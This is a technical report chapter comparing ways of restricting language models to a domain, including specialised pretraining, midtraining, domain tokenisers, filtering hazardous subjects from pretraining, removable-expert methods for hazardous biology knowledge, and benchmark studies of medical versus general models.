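Pruning and unlearning start with a model that has learned far more than its builders need, and it is hard to show that the surplus is gone. Builders who can afford to pretrain a model can instead choose what it learns. They might add extra data from their domain to a general collection, train on domain data alone, or train on a general collection with certain subjects left out. Adding domain data makes the model better in the domain without restricting it elsewhere. The other two approaches should restrict its capabilities.

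### Mixing domain data in from the start

A company with 300 million tokens of specialist text would usually fine-tune a general model on it. In March 2026, researchers at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, published tests of an alternative they call *specialised pretraining*. Developers mix the specialist text into the general data from the start of pretraining, repeating it many times, and then fine-tune the model on the same text.

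Let *T* be the total number of pretraining tokens, δ the share of them that comes from the domain dataset *D*, and |*D*| the number of tokens in that dataset. The number of passes the model makes through the dataset is

*E* = *T*δ / |*D*|.

With *T* = 200 billion and |*D*| = 300 million, *E* is about 33 when δ is 5 per cent and about 7 when δ is 1 per cent.

The DatologyAI team trained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general web text. The domain data came from three datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music in text notation, chemistry, and mathematical proofs. For comparison, they pretrained the same model on general text alone. They then fine-tuned every model on its domain until the loss on held-out domain text stopped falling. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter general model to see how much of the larger model's advantage the smaller specialised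 model could make up.

| Domain | Reduction in domain test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to the 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

A figure above 100 per cent in the last column means that the small model outperformed the large one, which happened only on proofs. The reductions in loss were small, but scores on multiple-choice tests also rose, by up to six percentage points in mathematics and four in music theory.

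### Why early exposure helps

Fine-tuning on a small dataset soon leads to overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at new text from the same domain. In these experiments, the test loss began to rise after about five passes of fine-tuning. During pretraining, the builders could repeat the same text dozens of times with much less harm, because it made up only a few per cent of each batch and training on general data alongside it reduced memorising. The music model with δ = 5 per cent had trained on the music 33 times before fine-tuning began, but it overfitted less during fine-tuning than the general model, which was training on that music for the first time.

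Early exposure also reduced forgetting. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, derive a bound that suggests why. If fine-tuning takes small steps of size η down the slope of the domain loss, then

rise in general loss ≤ −η × Σ(*g* · *d*) + *L* × η × (*J*₀ − *J*\*).

Here *g* and *d* are the gradients of the general loss and the domain loss at each step, and the sum runs over all the steps. *L* is a constant that limits how sharply the general loss can curve. *J*₀ is the domain loss when fine-tuning begins, and *J*\* is the lowest possible domain loss.

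The sum measures how much the domain and general losses conflict. When a step that improves the domain loss would worsen the general loss, *g* · *d* is negative and the bound rises. The last term measures how much the model still has to learn during fine-tuning. A model that has already trained on domain text starts with a lower *J*₀, so this term is smaller. The bound is only an upper limit on forgetting, and it assumes smoother losses and a simpler training method than builders use in practice. But it agrees with the DatologyAI team's measurements. Their specialised and general models had about the same general loss after pretraining, and a gap in that loss appeared during fine-tuning, when the general models needed larger changes to learn the domain.

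Replaying general data during fine-tuning did not make up for leaving specialist data out of pretraining. On music, 10 per cent replay helped the general model, but it still did worse than the specialised model did without replay. The researchers say they don't know exactly why mixing specialist data into pretraining has such a different effect from mixing general data into fine-tuning.

### How much domain data to mix in

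The benefit depends on how unfamiliar the domain is. The DatologyAI team tested this by varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in the general data for small models that learned to translate English into Japanese. When they cut the Japanese share from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the advantage of including translated sentence pairs from the start rose from about 2 to 5 per cent. Judging in advance how far a real domain lies from the general data is harder. The standard measures of text similarity disagreed about which of the three main domains was closest, and none of them ranked the benefits correctly. Only the general model's loss after fine-tuning did, and a builder can't know that loss without training that model.

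The amount of domain text also matters, because a smaller dataset is repeated more often. With 300 million tokens of music, the advantage kept growing as pretraining got longer. With 30 million or 3 million tokens, it shrank or turned into a disadvantage once pretraining reached 120 billion tokens. This follows from the formula for *E*, since even a 0.1 per cent share repeats 3 million tokens of music about 67 times in a run of 200 billion tokens. For the 30-million-token dataset, pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and adding 1 per cent music only for the last 20 billion worked better, because the model then made only about seven passes through the music. The model still overfitted the smallest dataset under this schedule.

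So there is no single best share. In runs of under 30 billion tokens, 10 per cent music gave the lowest loss. At 200 billion, between 2 and 5 per cent was best. To predict the turning point, the researchers split the domain test loss into the loss on the training text and the gap between training and test:

test loss = (*A* × *T*^(−*a*) + *C*) + *B* × *T*^*g*.

The part in brackets is the training loss, which keeps falling as *T* grows. The last term is the gap, which keeps growing because the model memorises more with each pass. The exponents *a* and *g* are positive, and all the fitted numbers except *A* vary with δ. The test loss reaches its minimum where the two rates of change cancel out, at *T* = (*aA* / *gB*)^(1/(*a*+*g*)). A larger share of domain data makes the gap grow faster, so the minimum comes sooner. Using only runs with shares up to 5 per cent, the researchers correctly predicted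 that a model trained with 10 per cent would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

DatologyAI's researchers conclude that fine-tuning a large general model often costs more in the long run than pretraining a small specialised one. By their estimate, a one-billion-parameter model with specialised pretraining becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned three-billion one after about a trillion tokens of use. The lower cost is decisive only if the small model is as good, which was true for proofs, nearly true for music, and far from true for chemistry. Their general models also had the same 200 billion tokens of pretraining as the specialised ones, whereas a company can download a general model that someone else trained on far more. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to take more care over pretraining data. The experiments make a good case for using domain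 data early if a company is already going to pretrain a model, but they are weaker evidence that it should start pretraining its own.

### Midtraining

Builders can also add the specialised data partway through, which is called *midtraining*. Unlike continued pretraining on domain data alone, midtraining keeps some general data in the mix.

Liu and colleagues pretrained models of between 70 million and a billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with general web text and adding various kinds of data at different points, a method called midtraining. Midtraining helped when the added data matched the later task and the task was very different from web text. In the largest model, a mix with 20 per cent code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89. A mix with 12 per cent mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.94 to 0.85 but did not lower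 the loss on Python. Neither mix made much difference to science questions or general instructions, which are closer to web text.

They then compared mixing with a complete switch to domain data, in the two smaller model sizes. These are the losses after fine-tuning for the model with 160 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Training before fine-tuning | Python | General text, after Python | Mathematics | General text, after mathematics |
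|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| General text with some domain data | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| General text, then domain data only | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mixed data gave the best results on every measure. In the 70-million-parameter model, it also beat the complete switch on every measure, even though the switched model had trained on about twice as much code, roughly 45 billion tokens against 23 billion.

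But the two models in this comparison also started on code at different times. The mixed model started after 12.6 billion tokens, while the model that switched completely to code did so only after 83 billion, so the mixed model had the advantage of an earlier start. Another of their experiments suggests that timing matters a great deal. An 80 per cent share of code gave the best results of any they tried when it was introduced early, but did much worse than 10 per cent when introduced after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a late start. Liu and colleagues think that a model's parameters may become less able to adapt as training goes on. The results support adding code early, or using a smaller share if it is added late, but they don't separate the benefit of keeping general data from the benefit of starting sooner.

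Repetition explains the apparent conflict with the finding that small music datasets did better when they were introduced late. Liu and colleagues chose their starting points to avoid repeating the specialised data, so starting early did not mean more passes through the same text.

### Training from scratch and the domain tokeniser

Training on a mix of general and domain data leaves a model with broad abilities. To get a model that learns only their domain, developers can start from random parameters and leave out general data, as Mini-Enedina's developers did. This also lets them change how the model splits text into tokens.

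A *tokeniser* splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model learns a list of numbers for each token in that vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A tokeniser built from general German text would have whole tokens for everyday words but might split *Myokardinfarkt* (heart attack) into four or five, while one built from medical text would probably keep more of the word together.

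A domain tokeniser gives specialist terms their own vocabulary entries, so the model doesn't have to assemble their meanings from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. It also fits more text into a model that accepts a limited number of tokens. However, a pretrained model stores a list of numbers for each token in its old vocabulary, and replacing the tokeniser discards much of what the model learned about words. Builders therefore mostly use domain tokenisers when they train a model from scratch.

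The best-known early example is PubMedBERT, the biomedical model mentioned above. An earlier model, BioBERT, had continued the pretraining of the general model BERT on biomedical text. PubMedBERT's makers instead trained from scratch with a biomedical vocabulary, and argued in 2021 that a mismatched vocabulary was the main factor limiting continued pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) recount this debate in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*.

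When Touchent and de la Clergerie compared PubMedBERT with newer models on 11 English biomedical tasks, it still scored best at finding mentions of anatomy and of diseases. Its average was 77.0, against 78.0 for a newer general model of about 150 million parameters after continued pretraining, and 78.7 for a larger one. On a task with long clinical documents, it scored 52 and the newer models scored about 61, because it accepts only 512 tokens at a time and they accept 8,192. The newer models differ from it in design and training data as well as in their starting point, so the comparison doesn't show whether training from scratch was the better choice.

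### German medicine

In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) made a closer comparison by training three models of the same design on the same 13.5 gigabytes of German medical text, some of it machine-translated from English. One model started from a general German model, one from random parameters with the general tokeniser, and one from random parameters with a medical tokeniser. Like BERT, these models learn by filling in hidden words, and builders use them to label or extract text rather than to chat.

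He and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Continued from a general model | From scratch, general tokeniser | From scratch, medical tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diagnoses, treatments and drugs in hospital discharge letters | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
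| Finding medication details in cardiology letters | 87.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| Finding detailed medical terms in cancer guidelines | 77.7 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Assigning disease codes to summaries of animal studies | 76.0 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| Assigning specialties to case reports | 94.2 | 94.6 | 92.2 |

The medical tokeniser helped most in finding mentions of drugs and diagnoses, where the exact term matters. It did not help classify whole documents, which depends more on the general sense of a passage. Continued pretraining was best only on the cancer guidelines.

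The biggest difference by far is on disease codes, where the continued model scored 13 points below the model trained from scratch and nearly 5 points below the general model it started from. He and colleagues suggest that what the model had learned from general text interfered, but they didn't test this. Most of the other gaps are small, and some of the published figures need care. The table of entity scores has identical rows for different models, including the continued model and its general starting point on cardiology letters. For discharge letters, the from-scratch model's score is 83.3 in the text but 82.1 in the table. The test set for specialties has only about 50 documents, so the half-point difference between the top scores isn't meaningful.

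French medical models show a similar split between kinds of task, but not the same winner. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's tests, DrBERT, a model trained from scratch, beat CamemBERT-bio, a model further trained from an existing one, on all six classification tasks. CamemBERT-bio did better on both tasks that involved finding medical terms.

### Software engineering

A comparison from July 2026 strongly favoured further training of existing models over training from scratch. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, collected 18.5 billion tokens of writing about computer programs, such as bug reports and questions on Stack Overflow. They trained 12 kinds of general model on 3.3 billion of those tokens, starting both from the published parameters and from random parameters with a new tokeniser. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks, such as recognising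 bug reports, detecting rudeness and estimating how much work a job would take.

On average, continued pretraining raised the score by 1.5 points over the published model, while models trained from scratch scored 9.4 points below it. Peña and Herbold report averages over the 20 tasks for each model. Some of them are:

| Model (parameters) | As published | Continued | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
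| BERT base (108 million) | 71.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| BERT large (334 million) | 62.6 | 69.6 | 21.1 |
| RoBERTa base (125 million) | 71.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa large (355 million) | 57.4 | 66.8 | 20.8 |
| ModernBERT base (150 million) | 70.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | 73.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion) | 74.6 | 74.4 | 66.5 |

BERT large and RoBERTa large, which learned almost nothing when trained from scratch, strongly affect the averages. Without them, training from scratch lowers the average by about 3.5 points, and continued pretraining raises it by only about 0.2. For most of these models, then, the best choice was arguably to keep the original pretraining unchanged. Peña and Herbold suspect that the published models had already learned this kind of writing, since so much of it is on the public web.

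Small models trained from scratch did better with more data. RoBERTa base scored 73.3 from scratch on 11.7 billion tokens, just short of the 73.5 it scored with continued pretraining on the same amount.

The amount of training probably explains much of the disagreement with the German study. He and colleagues trained each model for 100,000 steps, with 8,192 passages of up to 512 tokens per step, or up to 420 billion tokens counting repeats. That is more than a hundred times what most of the software models had. Peña and Herbold also used the same peak learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for continued and from-scratch models. It was one-sixtieth of the rate He and colleagues used to train from scratch. A low rate suits a model that needs only small adjustments but hinders one that has to learn everything. Peña and Herbold acknowledge that their shared settings were a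 compromise, that the new tokenisers may account for part of the gap, and that they ran each experiment only once.

These studies suggest that training from scratch can match or beat continued pretraining on some tasks, but only with a lot of computation and enough domain text. With a small budget, starting with a general model is usually better.

### How narrow is a model trained from scratch?

A model trained on one domain's text still learns whatever else that text contains. Peña and Herbold tested their models on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that need no specialist knowledge. The models trained from scratch scored 9.8 points below the published ones on average, but ModernBERT base was only 0.8 points below. Evidently, the models learned a fair amount of ordinary English from bug reports and forum posts. The size of the loss is hard to interpret, though, because most of these tasks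 offer two possible answers and the scores were not far above chance.

Outside language, the form of the data can restrict a model to its domain much more firmly. A typical weather model takes numbers for temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points on a grid around the globe, and returns the same quantities for a few hours later. Applying it repeatedly produces a forecast for several days ahead. Nobody can ask it about history, because its input and output layers, unlike Mini-Enedina's, cannot handle text.

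A model with a fixed format can still have accidental limits inside its domain. If the weather archive contains few tropical storms of a certain strength, the model may forecast such storms badly even though they fit its grid.

### Leaving chosen subjects out

Some builders want a model that is good at nearly everything but lacks one body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Its intended domain is everything except that subject. To build it, they can filter the pretraining data, usually by using a keyword list or a classifier to flag documents, which they discard before training begins.

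Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data is appealing because the model should have no knowledge of it to recover, whereas a model that has unlearned the subject may keep part of it. Someone with the right data and enough computation could still teach the filtered model the subject from the beginning, and a user could paste the missing information into a prompt.

A stricter filter removes more of the unwanted subject from the pretraining data, but it also removes more harmless documents that use the same vocabulary. Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from inferring some of the missing facts from related ones.

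Peña and Herbold filtered the software-engineering corpus from 90.8 billion tokens down to 30.9 billion, though they removed only about 6 per cent of the documents. They replaced all the program code with a placeholder, because they wanted the models to learn only from the prose, and removed markup and documents in languages other than English. They did not test how the filtering affected the models' ability to handle code.

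Filtering requires a new pretraining run whenever the developer changes which subjects to filter. Each run produces only the restricted model, so a laboratory that also wants a full version for authorised researchers has to pretrain twice.

### Removable experts

Some recent methods aim to produce versions with and without knowledge of a sensitive subject from a single model, by storing that knowledge in a part the developer can remove. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe earlier methods that do this during pretraining. In one, documents on the chosen subject can change only a reserved set of parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. Their own method, REX, starts from a general model that has already learned the subject.

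REX works on *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. One of the models in the study, Qwen3.5, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time, along with one that is always on. The method has these steps:

1. The developers count how often the router picks each expert for text on the hazardous subject and for general text. In each layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
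2. They train the enlarged model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text can't use the new experts, and changes only the old ones and the router. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. They delete the new experts, then apply a light round of unlearning to what is left.

The developers can put the new experts back to get a full version for authorised users.

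Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions to see whether the knowledge came back, and did the same with a standard unlearning method called RMU. These are the scores for biology, in per cent:

| Model | Original | REX | REX, after fine-tuning | RMU | RMU, after fine-tuning |
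|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

REX kept much more of the knowledge out than RMU did. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, so those experts held the missing knowledge.

The separation was less complete in Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts lowered its score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and the unlearning step caused the rest of the drop. Intern-S2 also regained the most after fine-tuning, so some of the removal was the fragile kind that REX was designed to avoid.

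The fine-tuning test also favours REX in one respect. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the new experts in place, so that those experts could absorb any related learning, and then deleted them. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the new experts, so any relearning would have to go into the parameters that remain. The training data also left out the life sciences. These results therefore show that the removal survives a developer's own routine fine-tuning, but not that it would survive a user's attempt to reverse it.

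Removing the biology material also weakened other abilities somewhat. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Jin and colleagues report a drop of less than three points, but they measure it from the enlarged model, which already scored lower than the original. Most of the decline was in subjects close to the removed material. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline across the three models. A public version made this way would be a worse medical assistant than the original, and this limit would be accidental if its developers still declared it fit for medicine.

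### Degrees of restriction

The table lists the methods from this section and the previous one, roughly in order of how early in training they act. The costs are rough estimates for models of the same size, assuming that a general model is already available for the methods that need one.

| Method | What the model learns | What remains outside the domain | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or topic filter | Nothing new | All its abilities | Very low |
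| Domain certification | Nothing new; a small second model learns the domain | All its abilities, behind a check | Low to train, higher for each answer |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | Which requests to decline | Most abilities, which later training may expose | Low |
| Unlearning | To fail on a chosen subject | Often a recoverable part of the subject | Low to moderate |
| Pruning with recovery training | Its domain skill again, after the damage | Unclear, because skills share components | Moderate |
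| Removable experts | To keep a chosen subject in separate parts | Most other abilities, and traces of the subject | Moderate; needs a mixture-of-experts model |
| Continued pretraining | More about the domain | Most general abilities, with some risk of forgetting | Moderate |
| Distillation on domain examples | The teacher's domain skill | Little, though some of the teacher's other traits may carry over | Moderate to high |
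| Midtraining | The domain alongside general subjects | General abilities | The later part of a pretraining run |
| Specialised pretraining | The domain alongside general subjects, from the start | General abilities | A full pretraining run |
| Pretraining with subjects left out | Everything except the filtered subjects | Whatever the filter missed or the model can infer | A full pretraining run, plus filtering |
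| Training from scratch on domain text | The domain, and whatever else its text contains | Some ordinary language | A full pretraining run, which can be cheap for a small model |
| Training from scratch on non-language data | How certain measurements relate to each other | Nothing that doesn't fit the input format | A full pretraining run, which can be cheap for a small model |

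## What a narrow training set costs in skill, and what it buys

A model has a limited number of parameters, and a narrow training set lets it use all of them on one domain, so Leitão Filho and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a general model of the same size there. They conjecture that for a given computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by its breadth of coverage can't exceed some limit, so a model that covers less can be more reliable. They haven't proved this, and they concede that the specialist's advantage depends on domains being fairly independent. If learning one domain makes another easier, leaving the first out of the training data can make a model worse at the second.

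### When a skill depends on simpler skills

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, *compositional multitask sparse parity*, in which a hard skill depends on easier ones. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits, and each control bit has its own set of positions among the task bits. If one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of the task bits at its positions. If several are on, the answer is the parity of the task bits at all their positions combined. The network receives only inputs and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

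A small example has two control bits, A and B, and six task bits, 1 0 1 1 0 1. A's positions are 1 and 4, and B's are 2 and 6.

| Control bits on | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The answer to the composite task in the last row is also the parity of the two answers above it, so a network that can already do A and B needs only one more step to do the composite task.

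The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four positions for each control bit, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of the 27 needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixed training were composite, so more practice on the composite task doesn't explain the difference.

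The composite task is hard to learn directly because a partly correct rule scores no better than a guess. A network that uses 15 of the 16 right positions is correct half the time, so training gives it almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple tasks let the network find four positions at a time, and then it only has to combine the four results.

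Michaud and colleagues think that the first hidden layer learns the simple parities and the second combines them. Their results with single-hidden-layer networks support this, since those networks learned the composite task much more slowly and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But 19 is still far more than none, so the simple tasks must also help in some way that doesn't need a second layer.

They warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that nobody knows whether real tasks show such strong effects. In many fields, builders can train good models on a single domain. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a vast collection of text. The extra tasks in the experiment were also exactly the components of the hard task. The result therefore supports including a skill's prerequisites in the training data, but it doesn't show that unrelated subjects would help.

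A narrow training set can include the easier material a model needs before it can learn the harder material. Mini-Enedina's builders started with 70 per cent deflection problems, 20 per cent stress problems and 10 per cent fatigue problems, the hardest kind, then gradually evened out the shares. This gave the model easier problems to learn from that were still about shafts. Builders who don't know what the prerequisites are might leave some out. For example, someone who trains a legal model only on contracts might omit the arithmetic or ordinary English needed to understand them.

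### Stein's paradox

Pooling data can help even when the subjects have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a statistician measures three unrelated quantities once each, and each measurement is the true value plus a random error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein's paradox is that another rule has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. One such rule multiplies every measurement by

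1 − 1/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squares of the three measurements. Each estimate then depends on all three measurements, even though the quantities are unrelated. In this invented example, *S* is 12.5, so the rule multiplies each measurement by 0.92:

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Measurement | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | |
| Squared error of the measurement | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
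| Adjusted estimate | 2.30 | 1.84 | 1.38 | |
| Squared error of the adjusted estimate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.14 |

The rule works because random errors tend to make the measurements too large as a group. On average, *S* exceeds the sum of the squared true values by 3, one for each error. Shrinking the measurements corrects for some of this excess. If all three true values are zero, the expected total error falls from 3 to 2. If they are far from zero, the rule hardly changes the measurements and the gain is close to zero. With only one or two quantities, no rule beats the plain measurements for every possible set of true values.

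El-Mhamdi and colleagues present the paradox as a possible theoretical reason why models trained on many kinds of data do so well. It is a weaker argument against specialists than it first appears, because it guarantees an improvement only in the total error. In the example, the estimate of the third quantity got worse. A builder who cares about only one domain therefore has no guarantee that pooling will improve the model there.

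Their other example, a recommender that learns one user's tastes partly from similar users, is a better argument for a broad training set. Similar users do have something in common, so data about one are evidence about another.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two replies to the statistical argument. One is that it doesn't account for computing resources, and an estimator that learns from everything may need far more of these than several specialised ones. They point out that scientists, too, have organised themselves into specialised communities. This reply is weaker for a builder who can download a general model, since someone else has already paid to train it.

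They also reply that the argument assumes all the data are safe to learn from. A general model needs varied data, usually from across the web, which makes it harder to tell a malicious document from an unusual but honest one. When a recommender pools its users' data, attackers can use fake accounts to influence what other people see. Combining details from different sources can also reveal who an anonymous user is. A small domain dataset is easier to inspect, but it isn't automatically safer, because each bad document that gets through makes up a larger share of it.

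### Medical models and the general models behind them

Early specialist language models included BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained in 2023 on a mix of financial and general text, and several fine-tuned medical models. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how a prompting method called Medprompt soon let a general model match or beat specially fine-tuned ones on standard medical tests. Medprompt gives the model worked examples chosen to suit each question, has it write out its reasoning, and combines its answers from several runs with the options in different orders. *OpenMedLM* found that prompting could also outperform medical fine-tuning in models whose parameters anyone can download.

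The more recent comparisons described here are medical, and their results may not carry over to finance or law. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best models for programming were general ones.

A medical model can be compared with the general model its builders started from, which shows what the medical training added. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, did this as part of a test of 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. They scored each model by its win rate, a weighted average of how often it beat the others. The table gives win rates on tasks with answers that a program can check:

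| General model | Win rate | Medical model built on it | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.321 | MedGemma | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.461 | MedGemma | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (235 billion) | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped four of the five models, and the smallest gained the most. Two of the gains are uncertain. Baichuan-M2's may come partly from its training to reason at length before answering, which the Qwen 2.5 model in the comparison doesn't do. For AntAngelMed, another table in *Medmarks* gives win rates of 0.487 and 0.489, which would make its gain negligible.

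Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its starting model on the checkable tasks, but better on open-ended ones, where other language models judged the answers. Its win rate there was 0.568, compared with 0.516 for Qwen3.

Other tests also found mixed effects. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17 and 20 per cent higher than the general models they came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could critically assess biomedical research articles, and only one pair of general and specialised models showed a statistically significant difference.

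### Medical models and the best general models

Someone choosing a model today cares more about how a specialist compares with the best general model. In *Medmarks*, general models from the large companies led on both kinds of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate on checkable tasks (0.663), and GPT-5.2 had the highest on open-ended tasks (0.639). Baichuan-M3, the strongest specialist, came eighth on checkable tasks and third on open-ended tasks.

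A specialist can also lose its lead when a new general model comes out. Baichuan-M2 beat the older model it was built on but narrowly lost to Qwen3 30B, a newer and slightly smaller general model, on checkable tasks, with a win rate of 0.552 to 0.559. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average, though AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, did best on the hardest test.

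On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well ahead of the best medical model, one of the Baichuan series. *LiveMedBench* argues that medical models still use their parameters efficiently, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 per cent, close to the 6.4 per cent scored by the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored 15.4 per cent, so the results don't show that medical tuning generally makes small models more efficient. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) likewise found that leading general models outperformed the strongest medical ones in psychiatry.

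Specialists did lead in some tests. *MEDSYN* (2026) asked models for a final diagnosis in complex clinical cases that combined several kinds of evidence. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, one of eight categories, medical models averaged 64.1 per cent, against 60 per cent for commercial models and 46.2 per cent for general open models with ten times as many parameters. *MEDSYN* suggests that fine-tuning captures links such as the one between the shape of a heart trace and the heart's electrical activity. But a four-point lead in one category out of eight could easily be chance.

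*GastroGPT* describes a language model customised for gastroenterology. Experts who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. The customised model did better on six of seven tasks, including taking a history and educating patients. Because the sample was small and the cases were simulated, the study provides some evidence that customising a model can improve its answers, but weaker evidence that gastroenterologists should switch to this one.

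### The dispute over OpenEvidence

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in which three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed two specialist medical services, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. About 40 per cent of physicians use OpenEvidence to answer medical questions, by the company's own estimate. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers used 500 questions from public tests, with three AI models as judges. After reviewers objected that the general models might have trained on the answers, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had three doctors from a panel of 12 rate each answer.

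OpenEvidence called for a retraction, accusing the researchers of serious errors and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann said the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their interests properly.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Without knowing the source, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and source quality,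 where it had its highest score (+38.8).

OpenEvidence collected the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians and 149 completed the evaluation, so the participants may not be typical. The lead shrank among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, but didn't disappear. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company, agreed the plan for collecting the data and fixed their method of analysis in advance.

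The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's real questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may take different problems to each kind of tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model. The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led in Feng and colleagues' test on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public collection, though its accuracy score there was only +14.1.

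When Feng and colleagues used the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers, the models mostly picked the same best system as the doctors but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The results from AI judges in Oermann's study are therefore less convincing than those from doctors.

Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence as a finished product, so their results don't show how much of its lead comes from medical training rather than from its sources and the way it presents them. They gave the general models web search but little medical prompting, and say that more careful prompting might have helped. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

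These medical results are only indirect evidence about narrow training sets. The specialists in the *Medmarks* table started as general models, so they benefited from broad training as well as medical data. Their gains show that adding domain data often helps, but not that removing all other data would.

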